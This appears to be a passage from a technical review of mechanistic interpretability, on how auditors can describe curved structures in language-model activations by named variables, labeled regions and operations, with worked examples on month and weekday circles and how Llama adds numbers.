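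The midpoint of the curve is at about 1970. An auditor who assumed even spacing would put it at 1950 and misread an activation there by about twenty years.

The researchers tried the logarithm only after the plain year had failed, and other functions that stretch recent years might fit about as well. The distances also depend on how they processed the activations, which they passed through an SAE and rescaled to equal length. The stretching isn't universal, since the ordinary calendar scale gave a correlation of 0.97 for days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model.

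The alternative is to measure a step by how much it changes the output. Sarfati and colleagues approvingly cite a proposal that the natural distance between two activations is the difference between the output distributions they produce. The two measures can disagree, as they did in the early-layer weekday experiments.

For the belief surface, we can work out the output scale if we assume that Llama's output matches the normal distribution exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is (Δμ)²/2σ² for normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Moving the mean from 500 to 550 gives a divergence of 3.1 when σ is 20 and 0.03 when σ is 200. Because the same step in the mean produces a hundred times more divergence in the narrow distribution than in the wide one, no single scale for the mean is correct for every σ.

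The better scale depends on the auditor's question. Distance along the curve helps an auditor read a value from an activation, while effect on output helps predict what an intervention will do. With either scale, it seems best to keep the familiar unit in the name, since people can think in calendar years, and to report next to it how the scale stretches that unit.

### How a named variable goes wrong

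A variable that is only correlated with the one a structure represents can fit the structure just as well. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined this in arithmetic, where every intermediate quantity has a name. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final digit 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve that seems to represent the final digit may really represent the product 21. For each quantity, they listed related quantities in advance, removed the related quantities' directions from the activations, and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for the original shape grew stronger, they counted the shape as *owned* by the quantity, and otherwise as *inherited*.

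Of the 1,330 verdicts across three models, 81% classified the shape as inherited. Only 46 cases passed all the tests, which also required that the quantity be readable, that the evidence for a shape be strong, and that deleting the shape's directions change the output. That 81% is not the share of wrong names. For example, the final digit depends entirely on the product 21, so the test was bound to call its shape inherited, even if the model goes on to use the digit. Owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41% against 42%). The result does show that a good fit rarely singles out one name when related quantities are available.

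A fit may also hold only for the prompts that produced it. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich switched to generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the sky sphere nearly disappeared from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. Tiblias and colleagues found that dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was who came first, but the activations at the same place formed clusters when the question was who was born in spring. The label "date, on a circle" is therefore accurate only for the first question.

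A continuous name also implies that the points between the measured values mean something. Gupta and colleagues call this the *continuous manifold assumption*, and their weekday results are the main evidence against taking it for granted. *MAxBench* (2026) partly checks the assumption by sampling points along a fitted curve, inserting them into the model, and testing whether the outputs are always valid values of the concept and cover all of its values. This would catch a curve that strays outside the concept, but a weekday circle could pass even if it only joined separate points, with every point between Tuesday and Wednesday producing one of those two days.

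Finally, the structure may have no human name. Modell and colleagues found further structure in the components they discarded to obtain simple distances. They think a model could arrange a concept in a way that is useful for its computation but that people have no word for. Even for a familiar concept such as emotion, it is hard to say what the variable should be. Someone who needs a label will probably choose the closest existing word, and a moderately good fit will seem to confirm it.

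### The objection to supervised fitting

All of these methods receive the variable's values in advance, so they can find the structure they look for even when the model doesn't have it. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and with fewer examples than entries, a linear map can usually reproduce any labels, including random ones. A circle in the data used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the model represents the variable as a circle.

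Testing on held-out data answers this part of the objection, and all the methods above do some of it. Tiblias and colleagues also repeated their fit of durations to a straight line with shuffled labels. Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with the shuffled ones, where higher is better. The sky map's small number of adjustable parameters is a further safeguard. Its linear map from eight components to three coordinates has only 27 parameters for 188 objects, and PCA chose the components without using any coordinates.

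Comparing shapes can also give an unexpected answer. Earlier researchers had reported that numbers lie on a helix in the three models that Kumar and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues compared several candidate shapes, including a simple helix and a smooth trend, using a measure of evidence that penalizes unneeded flexibility. In all 338 comparisons with the strongest support, the best-supported shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, the surface of a ring. They regard this as a refinement of the helix account.

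These replies show that the activations carry the variable and that one shape fits better than the others on the list. They don't rule out a correlated variable, which would fit held-out data from the same source equally well. They also don't account for choices made before the fitting. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept only prompts that asked about close neighbors in the night sky, partly because these gave better results, and leaving out one object at a time can't correct for that. None of these methods will find the right variable if nobody proposes it, and Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests proposed shapes and does not discover new ones.

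## Describing the structure by labeled regions

People can describe a structure without knowing any variable for it by dividing it into pieces and labeling each one. A full region description gives the location of each piece, the values it covers, how far it overlaps its neighbors, and how the pieces connect. For a circle of calendar dates, one entry might read: *February: active from late January to early March, strongest in mid-February, between January and March.* An auditor could reconstruct the circle from all twelve entries, but could do so from the twelve names alone only if they already knew the calendar.

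The connections between regions are the easiest part to leave out. In mathematics, an *atlas* covers a manifold with overlapping *charts*, and *transition maps* convert one chart's coordinates into another's where they overlap. Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, build such an atlas for images. Their charts separate types of shoes or faces without using labels. The researchers then recover the overlaps and transition maps, so a user can move between charts while staying close to realistic images. A list of each region's neighbors is a substitute that takes less work to produce, and for the months of the year it is enough to restore the order.

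### Tiling and tuning curves

Most region descriptions take each region's range, peak and overlaps from the tuning curve of an SAE feature. One curve is ambiguous by itself. If the February feature fires at half its maximum strength, the date could be before the peak or after it, or the text could be about mid-February but mention the date only in passing. A second feature helps settle this. If the March feature is also firing, the date is probably late in February.

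Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* how tiling can arise in the simplest case. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle of radius one. Each feature fired on an arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter in the larger SAEs. The circle is the same everywhere, so the data don't determine where an arc should begin.

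The reason for the shorter arcs is in the training loss, which adds a penalty on the feature strengths *s*ⱼ to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j$$

Suppose that *k* directions of length one are evenly spaced around the circle, and that the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. When those two are far apart, their contributions partly cancel, so the strengths have to be larger. Averaged over the circle, the sum of the strengths is

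$$\frac{\tan(\pi/k)}{\pi/k}$$

which is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. It can't go below 1, because the contributions have to reach a point at distance one. Real SAEs also accept some reconstruction error in exchange for a lower penalty, but the incentive is the same. It is a weak one. With λ = 0.1, going from 4 features to 24 saves less than 0.03 per point, and Michaud and colleagues also found that finer tiling reduced the loss only slightly.

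A weak incentive could still matter in a large dictionary, because features spent on a common manifold are not available for rare concepts. Suppose that the *i*-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that *n* features bring the loss on any one concept down to *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of *N* features covers a number of distinct concepts that grows only as

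$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In one simulation, where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts. If this happened in a real model, an auditor looking for a rare unwanted behavior might find no feature for it.

Michaud and colleagues are unsure whether this happens in practice, and their best evidence against it comes from another toy experiment. Real features vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the center, as Engels and colleagues saw with the weekdays. When the toy data included this variation, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. For a circle that means four features, probably one for each end of two axes. Each can fire on up to half the circle, so a list of the four would be a poor description of the circle's regions.

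They also looked for tiling in real SAEs by searching for features whose directions nearly coincide. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, few features had a very close neighbor. Some dictionaries contained 10 to 100 features with a neighbor at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbors never fired. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°, so on a circle this threshold would only detect tilings of about 26 features or more. It would miss a tiling of twelve month features, which would be 30° apart with a similarity of 0.87. The ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example of coarse tiling in a real model, and Bhalla and colleagues found tiles in Llama 3.1 8B.

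### What a coarse label loses

The circle also lets us calculate how many regions a description needs. If we divide a circle of radius 1 into *k* equal arcs and name each arc after its midpoint, a reader who knows only the name can be wrong about the angle by up to 180/*k* degrees. If the reader instead draws a straight line between neighboring midpoints, which are 360/*k* degrees apart, the line passes inside the circle and is at most 1 − cos(π/*k*) away from it.

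| Number of arcs | Largest error from the name alone | The same error if the circle is a year | Largest gap from a straight line, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.7° | 26 days | 0.099 |
| 12 | 15° | 15 days | 0.034 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 8 days | 0.009 |

Doubling the number of arcs halves the error from the name but cuts the gap to about a quarter. So even a few regions trace the circle well if the reader can interpolate between them, which requires the strengths of neighboring regions as well as the top label.

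For example, suppose the January midpoint is at 0°, the February midpoint is at 30°, and an activation is 0.75 of the first plus 0.25 of the second. The label "January" alone only narrows the angle to between −15° and 15°. Averaging the two midpoints, weighted by their strengths, gives 7.5°, close to the true angle of 7.4°. Even with only seven regions, this weighted average is never off by more than 0.7°, which is less than a tenth of the maximum error when using 24 region names alone.

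The example assumes that the strengths act as weights on the two midpoints. Real tuning curves may have other shapes, and then the reader needs the curves to convert strengths into a position. The example also assumes that positions between the midpoints are meaningful. On the weekday circle they apparently aren't, so describing it by the seven day names loses very little information.

### Fitting regions directly

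An SAE is a roundabout way to find regions, since they appear only as a by-product of its penalty. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit the regions themselves, using a *mixture of factor analyzers*. In this model, an activation *x* from region *k* has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \epsilon$$

where μ*ₖ* is the center of the region, the columns of *W*ₖ are a few directions in which activations vary around that center, *z*ₖ gives the position along those directions, and ε is noise. The researchers fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and from Gemma 2 2B. Every activation then gets a *responsibility* for each region, which is the probability that the region produced it:

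$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, p(x \mid i)}$$

Here π*ₖ* is how common region *k* is, and *p*(*x* | *k*) is how well the region fits the activation.

To label a region, a language model reads 25 passages that fit it well and names their theme. For each local direction, it also reads the 12 passages furthest out at either end and labels the two ends separately. One region in Llama centers on the word "National". One of its local directions leads toward sports leagues and another toward committees and congresses. Labels for single directions call for some caution, because the method determines the local subspace but not the axes within it. A rotated set of axes would fit the data equally well and might need different labels.

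Some regions cover a broad theme, such as film genres, and others cover a single word in different contexts. Related regions often lie close together. For example, the regions for happiness and surprise belong to a neighborhood that covers emotions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% shared it with all three. The other 39% had no such neighbor, so an auditor can't rely on the distance between centers to tell which regions belong together.

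An activation's position within a region can matter as much as which region it is in. Shafran and colleagues tested this by changing parts of Gemma's activations and checking whether its answers changed as intended. For facts such as the continent a city is in, using only the regions' centers worked as well as using the full description. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centers reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. An auditor who had only the region names would miss most of what the model represents about the answer's position.

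Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of the mixture's average activation, weighted by size, came from parts that people could interpret, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison is uneven because people evaluated the mixture's local part by judging whether an activation's nearest neighbors in the region shared a concept, while a language model judged whether each SAE feature's existing label was related to the text. Some of the difference may therefore come from poor SAE labels.

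### What a region's name implies

The idea that concepts are regions is much older than SAEs. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people organize concepts in spaces where distance represents dissimilarity and the axes are qualities such as temperature or hue. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a property such as "red" or "sweet" is a region in one domain, while a concept such as "apple" combines regions for color, shape and taste.

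Gärdenfors holds that these regions are *convex*, meaning that any point between two instances of a concept is also an instance. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), he supports this with experiments on how people divide up colors and with the argument that convex regions are easy to learn. Convex regions also arise if each concept has a typical example and every point belongs to the concept whose example is nearest.

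Convexity lets an auditor extend a label beyond the inputs that someone has checked. If the region labeled "February" is convex, the activations between any two of its members should also count as "February". On a curved structure, "between" can mean along a straight line or along the manifold. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured both in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. For straight lines, they took pairs of activations that a network assigned to the same class, placed ten points between them, ran the rest of the network on each point and counted how many stayed in the class. For the manifold, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbors and measured how much of the shortest path between two members of a class stayed inside it.

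Researchers found approximately convex regions in models for images, audio, human movement, text and medical images. In the last layer, straight-line convexity follows automatically from how these classifiers choose a class, so the evidence comes from the earlier layers. The experiments tested regions defined by the networks' own predicted classes, so a region that an auditor has drawn and named would need its own test.

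Some ordinary concepts are clearly not convex. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. It could separate the four animals with flat boundaries and still have tigers and zebras at opposite corners, with lions and cows at the other two. No flat boundary would then separate striped animals from plain ones. Earlier methods looked for a single "stripes" direction and would fail here. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead start from *N* activations *h*ₙ⁺ with the concept and *N* activations *h*ₙ⁻ without it, and ask which set is denser around a given point *h*:

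$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

The function κ is large for points that are close together. The concept's region is roughly where ρ is positive, and it may consist of several separate clusters. In practice, a faster classifier built on the same idea replaces this calculation. An auditor given the label "stripes" for a region with separate tiger and zebra clusters would also need to know that it has two parts, because a point halfway between them may not represent anything striped. The method doesn't show where a point lies within the region, so it can't replace a tuning curve.

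### Do the regions belong to the model or to the tool?

On the toy circle, the SAE clearly creates the arcs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case that real models have units of their own. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed dictionary, and prove that, under certain conditions, a small SAE will recover the most common ones. A larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones.

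The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a close match in every larger SAE. Matching features by where they fired instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while PCA directions overlapped by at most 15%.

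Their theory also offers an explanation for why features seem to split as SAEs grow. The smallest SAE for Google's embedding model had a feature for words beginning with "a", which fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% of those words, because a separate "ab" feature fired instead. At 131,072 features, the figure was back to 95%, even though the "ab" feature was still there. The split disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at once. So if an auditor finds a hole in the region for "a", it may be caused by the training setting that limits how many features the SAE can use at once.

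Peng and colleagues picked twelve month features, recorded their strengths on the 366 dates of the calendar, and applied PCA to the strengths without using the features' directions. The result still showed the curved structure of the dates. The same analysis with eight color features showed a curved structure for 374 colors. They conclude that curved structures are compatible with a dictionary of basic features.

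That seems right, but it doesn't show that the boundaries between the features belong to the model. Overlapping tuning curves around a circle will produce a loop wherever the boundaries fall, and the arbitrary arcs of the toy SAEs would pass the same test. The researchers chose the features by inspection, and every date they used contained the name of its month, so the month features might only be detecting that word. Phrases such as "the 45th day of the year" would be a better test. The color features are more convincing because the inputs were numerical color codes and the same features fired on text and paintings with matching colors.

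Other evidence, however, shows that the features depend on the SAE used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting values, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. The overlap also depended on the type of SAE. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features of a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and advised choosing a size that suits the task.

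The 70% and 30% figures conflict less than they appear to. A small dictionary holds mostly common features, which Peng and colleagues predict will be stable, while a large one also includes many rare ones. The models also differed, and Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on the internal activations of language models. The breakdown of features is harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues write large-SAE features as mixtures of small-SAE features, and Peng and colleagues do the reverse. If each set can be written in terms of the other, the breakdown can't show which features are basic.

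*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that fail to recur from one training run to the next still tend to lie in subspaces that do recur. For a curved feature, this suggests that the subspace is a property of the model, but the way an SAE divides it may not be. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that several tilings of one manifold can be equally valid.

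None of these percentages specifically measures tiles on a manifold, so a more direct experiment is needed. Someone could take one well-understood structure, train SAEs of different sizes and types from different starting values, and record where each tuning curve peaks and where neighboring curves cross. If the crossings keep falling in the same places, the activations probably contain real boundaries. On a uniform circle, the crossings should move from run to run. Haiku's count ranges pass part of this test, since they were similar across three dictionary sizes. The next step would be to move an activation steadily across a boundary and see whether the output changes suddenly there, as it did between weekdays in an early layer of Llama.

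Someone still has to decide how finely to describe the structure. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups SAE features into an atlas, and its authors tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 regions. They scored each option partly on how well the features clustered and partly on a language model's ratings of the resulting descriptions. They say the ratings were used only to choose a level of detail and do not validate the atlas. Other region descriptions could usefully carry the same warning.

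### Where regions work and where they fail

Regions work best for structures that are clustered, like the weekdays, or uneven, like Haiku's character counts, because each region can be as wide as it needs to be. They are also useful when nobody can name a variable. It is hard to name a scale that runs from happiness to surprise, but both regions are easy to label.

The most common failure is probably a false boundary. On a smooth circle divided into twelve equal labeled arcs, two points 1° apart can have different labels, while two points almost 30° apart can share one. A reader would wrongly expect the model to treat the first pair as less alike than the second. Stating where the labels overlap helps, as does giving the strength of each label instead of only the strongest label.

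The order of the regions is also easy to lose, and a neighbor list preserves it only if the neighbors are right. In this case, 39% of regions have no neighbor with the same theme, which suggests that someone should check the neighbors.

Finally, the labels may not cover the whole structure. With an SAE, the auditor can notice that none of the labeled features is firing. A mixture model's responsibilities don't reveal the gap, because they always add up to one. For example, an activation on a line might lie between two equally common regions with the same spread, 10 standard deviations from one center and 11 from the other. The nearer region would get a responsibility of 0.99997, even though the activation is nothing like the examples behind either label. An auditor therefore also needs to know how well the activation fits the winning region, which *p*(*x* | *k*) measures before the responsibilities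 are normalized.

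## Describing the structure by the operations that act on it

A variable's name or a list of regions lets an auditor work out where on a manifold an activation lies, but not what later layers do with it. An operation description fills this gap with the claim that the model applies a map to the structure, such as a rotation, and that the map matches a change in the concept, such as "three days later".

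### Testing a proposed operation

Let φ(*z*) be the point that represents the value *z*, and let *R*_δ be the map that supposedly adds δ to it. The test is whether

$$R_\delta\,\phi(z) \approx \phi(z+\delta)$$

holds for every *z* with the same *R*_δ. Without that condition the test would be empty, because some map will always carry any one point to any other. The property is a case of *equivariance*. By the standard definition, which *EquiVLA* (2026) states in general form, a function is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying a matching transformation to its output.

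On a circle of period *T*, the map turns every point by 360δ/*T* degrees:

$$\phi(z) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi z}{T} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi z}{T} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi \delta}{T} & -\sin\frac{2\pi \delta}{T} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi \delta}{T} & \cos\frac{2\pi \delta}{T} \end{pmatrix}$$

"Three days later" is then a turn of 154° on the weekday circle, and "six months later" is a half turn on a circle of months. On an evenly spaced straight line, adding δ is a shift by a fixed amount. A fixed shift along GPT-2's curve of years would not add the same number of years everywhere, because the scale is stretched. If the logarithmic scale is exact, a step that goes from 1900 to 1910 would go from 1989 only to the middle of 1991.

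To measure the misfit, fit *R*_δ on some values and compute the error on the others:

$$E(\delta) = \frac{\sum_z \lVert R_\delta\,\phi(z) - \phi(z+\delta)\rVert^2}{\sum_z \lVert \phi(z+\delta) - \bar\phi \rVert^2}$$

Here φ̄ is the average of the points. An error of 0 means a perfect fit, and an error of 1 means the fit is no better than always guessing the average. It also helps to fit an unrestricted linear map to the same data, because if that map fits much better than the rotation, "rotation" is the wrong word.

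*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a different kind of map. The study tested whether Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, represents the result of a sum the same way whether the sum is typed or shown in a picture. Each map was scored by how well it let the researchers change the model's answer, with 100% for directions learned on the target format and 0% for random ones. Reusing one format's directions for the other scored 53%. A fitted rotation with a single scale factor scored 91% on held-out sums, and an unrestricted linear map scored 96%. A random rotation failed. The fitted rotation and scaling therefore capture most of the relationship between the two formats.

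Any evenly spaced circle would pass the geometric test, even if the model never applied the map. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44° to 60° between neighboring days. A one-day turn of 51.4° misses the next day by at most 8.4°, and *E* would be no more than about 0.02 if all seven days were equally far from the center. To support the claim that the model applies the map, someone has to find where the model combines the two inputs and change the representation there.

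### A half turn or a sum?

Suppose someone asks Llama for the month six months after August. On a circle with January at 30° and December at 360°, August is at 240°. Adding a half turn, or 180°, gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers expected models to use their circles of months and weekdays this way.

Feucht and colleagues first located the step where Llama combines the month with the number of months to add. They used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small subspace whose contents can be swapped between two prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. For example, copying the contents of the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to "December".

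At layer 18, on the last token of the question, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number of months did in 97.5%. The researchers made these swaps in the activation just before it enters the layer's *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), the part that processes each token separately. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but the researchers could swap the answer itself with 85% success. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed a similar change at the same MLP.

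These swaps show where the answer forms, but they would work equally well if it were a position on a circle of months. That is why the researchers also copied results from month questions into addition problems, as in the August example that gave 14. Llama answered with the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. (The researchers suspect that Llama leaves the hundreds place undefined in month questions, where sums are always small.)

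The results also differed between questions with the same answer. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, the same point on a circle of months, but in the addition problem the sums 9 and 21 produced different numbers. A plain half-turn account can't explain this, because a point on the circle doesn't show how many times the calculation has gone around.

Copying in the other direction worked too. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce February. For months, these transfers worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly by itself, and they worked at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks.

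### How Llama adds the numbers

Llama does use rotation in a sense, but its circles represent numbers rather than months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses the number 17 as an example. It is at 1 on a mod-2 circle, 2 on a mod-5 circle, 7 on a mod-10 circle and 17 on a mod-100 circle. Each position is the remainder after dividing 17 by the circle's period. The mod-2 circle shows whether a number is odd, and the mod-10 circle shows its last digit.

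To find these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes for each period *T* from 1 to 150, using only addition problems:

$$w_{\sin}\cdot h + b_{\sin} \approx \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}, \qquad w_{\cos}\cdot h + b_{\cos} \approx \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

Here *h* is the activation at the end of "*a* + *b* =", and the two outputs give a position on the circle. The probes worked for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The signal was sharpest for periods up to 20 and more spread out among neighboring periods above 20. *Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), an independent replication, reports R² above 0.93 for all six periods. At layer 18, the same probes also traced circles for months, weekdays and hours.

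We can now follow "six months after August" through the calculation. Llama treats August as 8, and the sum on each circle is the sum of two angles:

| Circle | Six | August (8) | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| mod 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| mod 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |
| mod 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |
| mod 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14 |

The largest sum in these month questions is 36, from December plus twenty-four months. A remainder of 4 on the mod-10 circle therefore leaves 4, 14, 24 and 34 as possible sums. The mod-20 circle rules out 4 and 24, and the mod-50 circle rules out 34. Later layers turn the remaining sum, 14, into February. In exact arithmetic the mod-50 circle would be enough alone, but a small error there could change the answer because 14 is only 7.2° from 13 and 15, whereas on the mod-2 circle it is directly opposite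 both.

Much of this computation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a fixed function, and multiplies the result by the other. It then adds its own direction to the activation, scaled by that product. In one neuron, for example, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron contributes strongly only when both conditions hold. It takes several neurons with the same period to turn that period's circle as the operation test requires. Their contributions add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct angle.

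Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 81% to 37% on month questions that added up to twelve months. When the researchers instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86% on addition and 78% on the month questions. This is good evidence that Llama uses the same neurons for both tasks.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the sum directly. In "four months after March" the sum is 7, so moving every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average the answers followed the target, even though the probes had not been trained on month questions. Steering was less reliable on individual prompts. It mostly worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January".

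The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and Goodfire calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete". In Yudin's replication, steering produced the intended answer in 60% of addition problems, 55% of weekday questions and 65% of month questions, all far above chance. A fivefold enlargement worked better, raising the rate for months to 79%. The tenfold setting was therefore probably stronger than necessary, but even a fivefold enlargement relies on activations that Llama would not normally produce.

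### The Clock account of addition

The idea that networks add by turning circles comes from much smaller models. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts how Nanda and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo a prime. After seeing only 30% of the possible pairs, the network could answer the rest. It represented each number as an angle and combined angles using identities such as

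$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Zhong and colleagues named this method the *Clock* algorithm and found that some similar networks used a different method, which they called *Pizza*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why one circle was not enough for the small network either. If the answer is 13, 12 and 14 also score highly on a slowly turning circle, so the network needs faster-turning circles to tell the three numbers apart.

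*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) extended the account to three ordinary language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It described each number as a point on a generalized helix, made of one straight direction and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Replacing real activations with fitted points on the helix preserved much of the information that GPT-J needed to add.

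They also tested whether GPT-J might be adding positions on a line. A straight line fitted the number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. This is a further reason not to infer which operation a model uses from how well a shape fits its representations.

The account had two gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and only guessed that it used the identity above. The helix for the sum also explained Llama's behavior less well than that of the other models. They suspected that Llama's MLPs, which multiply two weighted sums in each neuron, let it use other methods. The later neuron study partly fills the first gap, since the identity needs products of this kind. It also extends the account to months and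 weekdays, where the computation uses different circles from the ones people expected.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a single algorithm to find. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews rival accounts in which models process digits separately, use particular attention heads for carrying, or rely on a collection of heuristics. Some of the disagreement may come from describing the model at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to multiples of five looks like a heuristic by itself, but like part of a Clock when grouped with its neighbors.

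Models can differ in how they represent a result. Juan and colleagues found that the 11 directions closest to such circles recovered 84% of the effect of swapping a result in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and its internal result also carries information about the digits still to come. An auditor shouldn't apply Llama's description to Gemma without new tests.

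### When an operation description is worth the cost

An auditor who only wants to read the month from an activation doesn't need to know which operations act on the structure. Feucht and colleagues used 4,096 pairs of prompts per task just to find the subspaces, and they repeated the search across layers and subspace sizes. This work is easier to justify when the auditor needs to predict behavior on new inputs or explain an error.

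If Llama answers month questions by rotating a circle of months, "four months after January" and "four months after November" should be equally easy, since a circle has no first month. If it adds numbers, the second question requires an extra step, because 11 + 4 is 15, which has to be converted to March. Llama correctly answered every question with a sum of 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for sums from 25 to 36.

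The fall could partly reflect how rarely people write about adding twenty months, but the internal sums support the other explanation. For questions that Llama answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the internal result into an addition problem revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June. An auditor would learn more from testing dates that cross the end of the year than from testing more additions.

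Describing the operations can also help explain error patterns that an auditor could not predict from the label "adds two numbers". When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly ten too low or ten too high about 74% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these errors to the final step, where GPT-J's output scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the answer also score highly. They also found evidence against a failure to carry, since answers ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

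### Where operation descriptions fail

An operation may work only in part of the range. GPT-J seems to represent numbers from 100 upward in a different space from smaller ones, so a rotation fitted to two-digit numbers may not work on three-digit numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) reports a more basic failure in Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each input but could barely read the last digit of the sum. Extra training made the sum's last digit readable too, but the model still did not learn a rule for addition that extended beyond the training range.

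Feucht and colleagues tested only forward steps, so their description doesn't cover "four months before July" or the number of months between two dates. They also didn't work out how Llama converts 14 into February.

For weekdays, even the numbering is uncertain. When the researchers copied weekday results into addition problems, the answers were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand the numbering, though deleting the 28 neurons does reduce weekday accuracy. The description "Llama adds to find the day" is therefore well supported, but an auditor can't use the ordinary calendar to predict the intermediate number.

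A second difficulty is that a model may spread the work over many components. The researchers chose the cutoff for the 28 neurons by eye and probably missed some neurons with long periods. When Yudin removed the number circles from eight layers at once, weekday accuracy fell from 69% to 29%, which is still twice chance. His results for layer 18 alone are hard to interpret because one ablation barely reduced weekday accuracy, another reduced it to about 25%, and he does not reconcile the two. The eight-layer result suggests that Llama has other ways to count, so "Llama uses this addition mechanism" is a safer claim than "Llama counts only in this way".

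### Putting an operation into plain words

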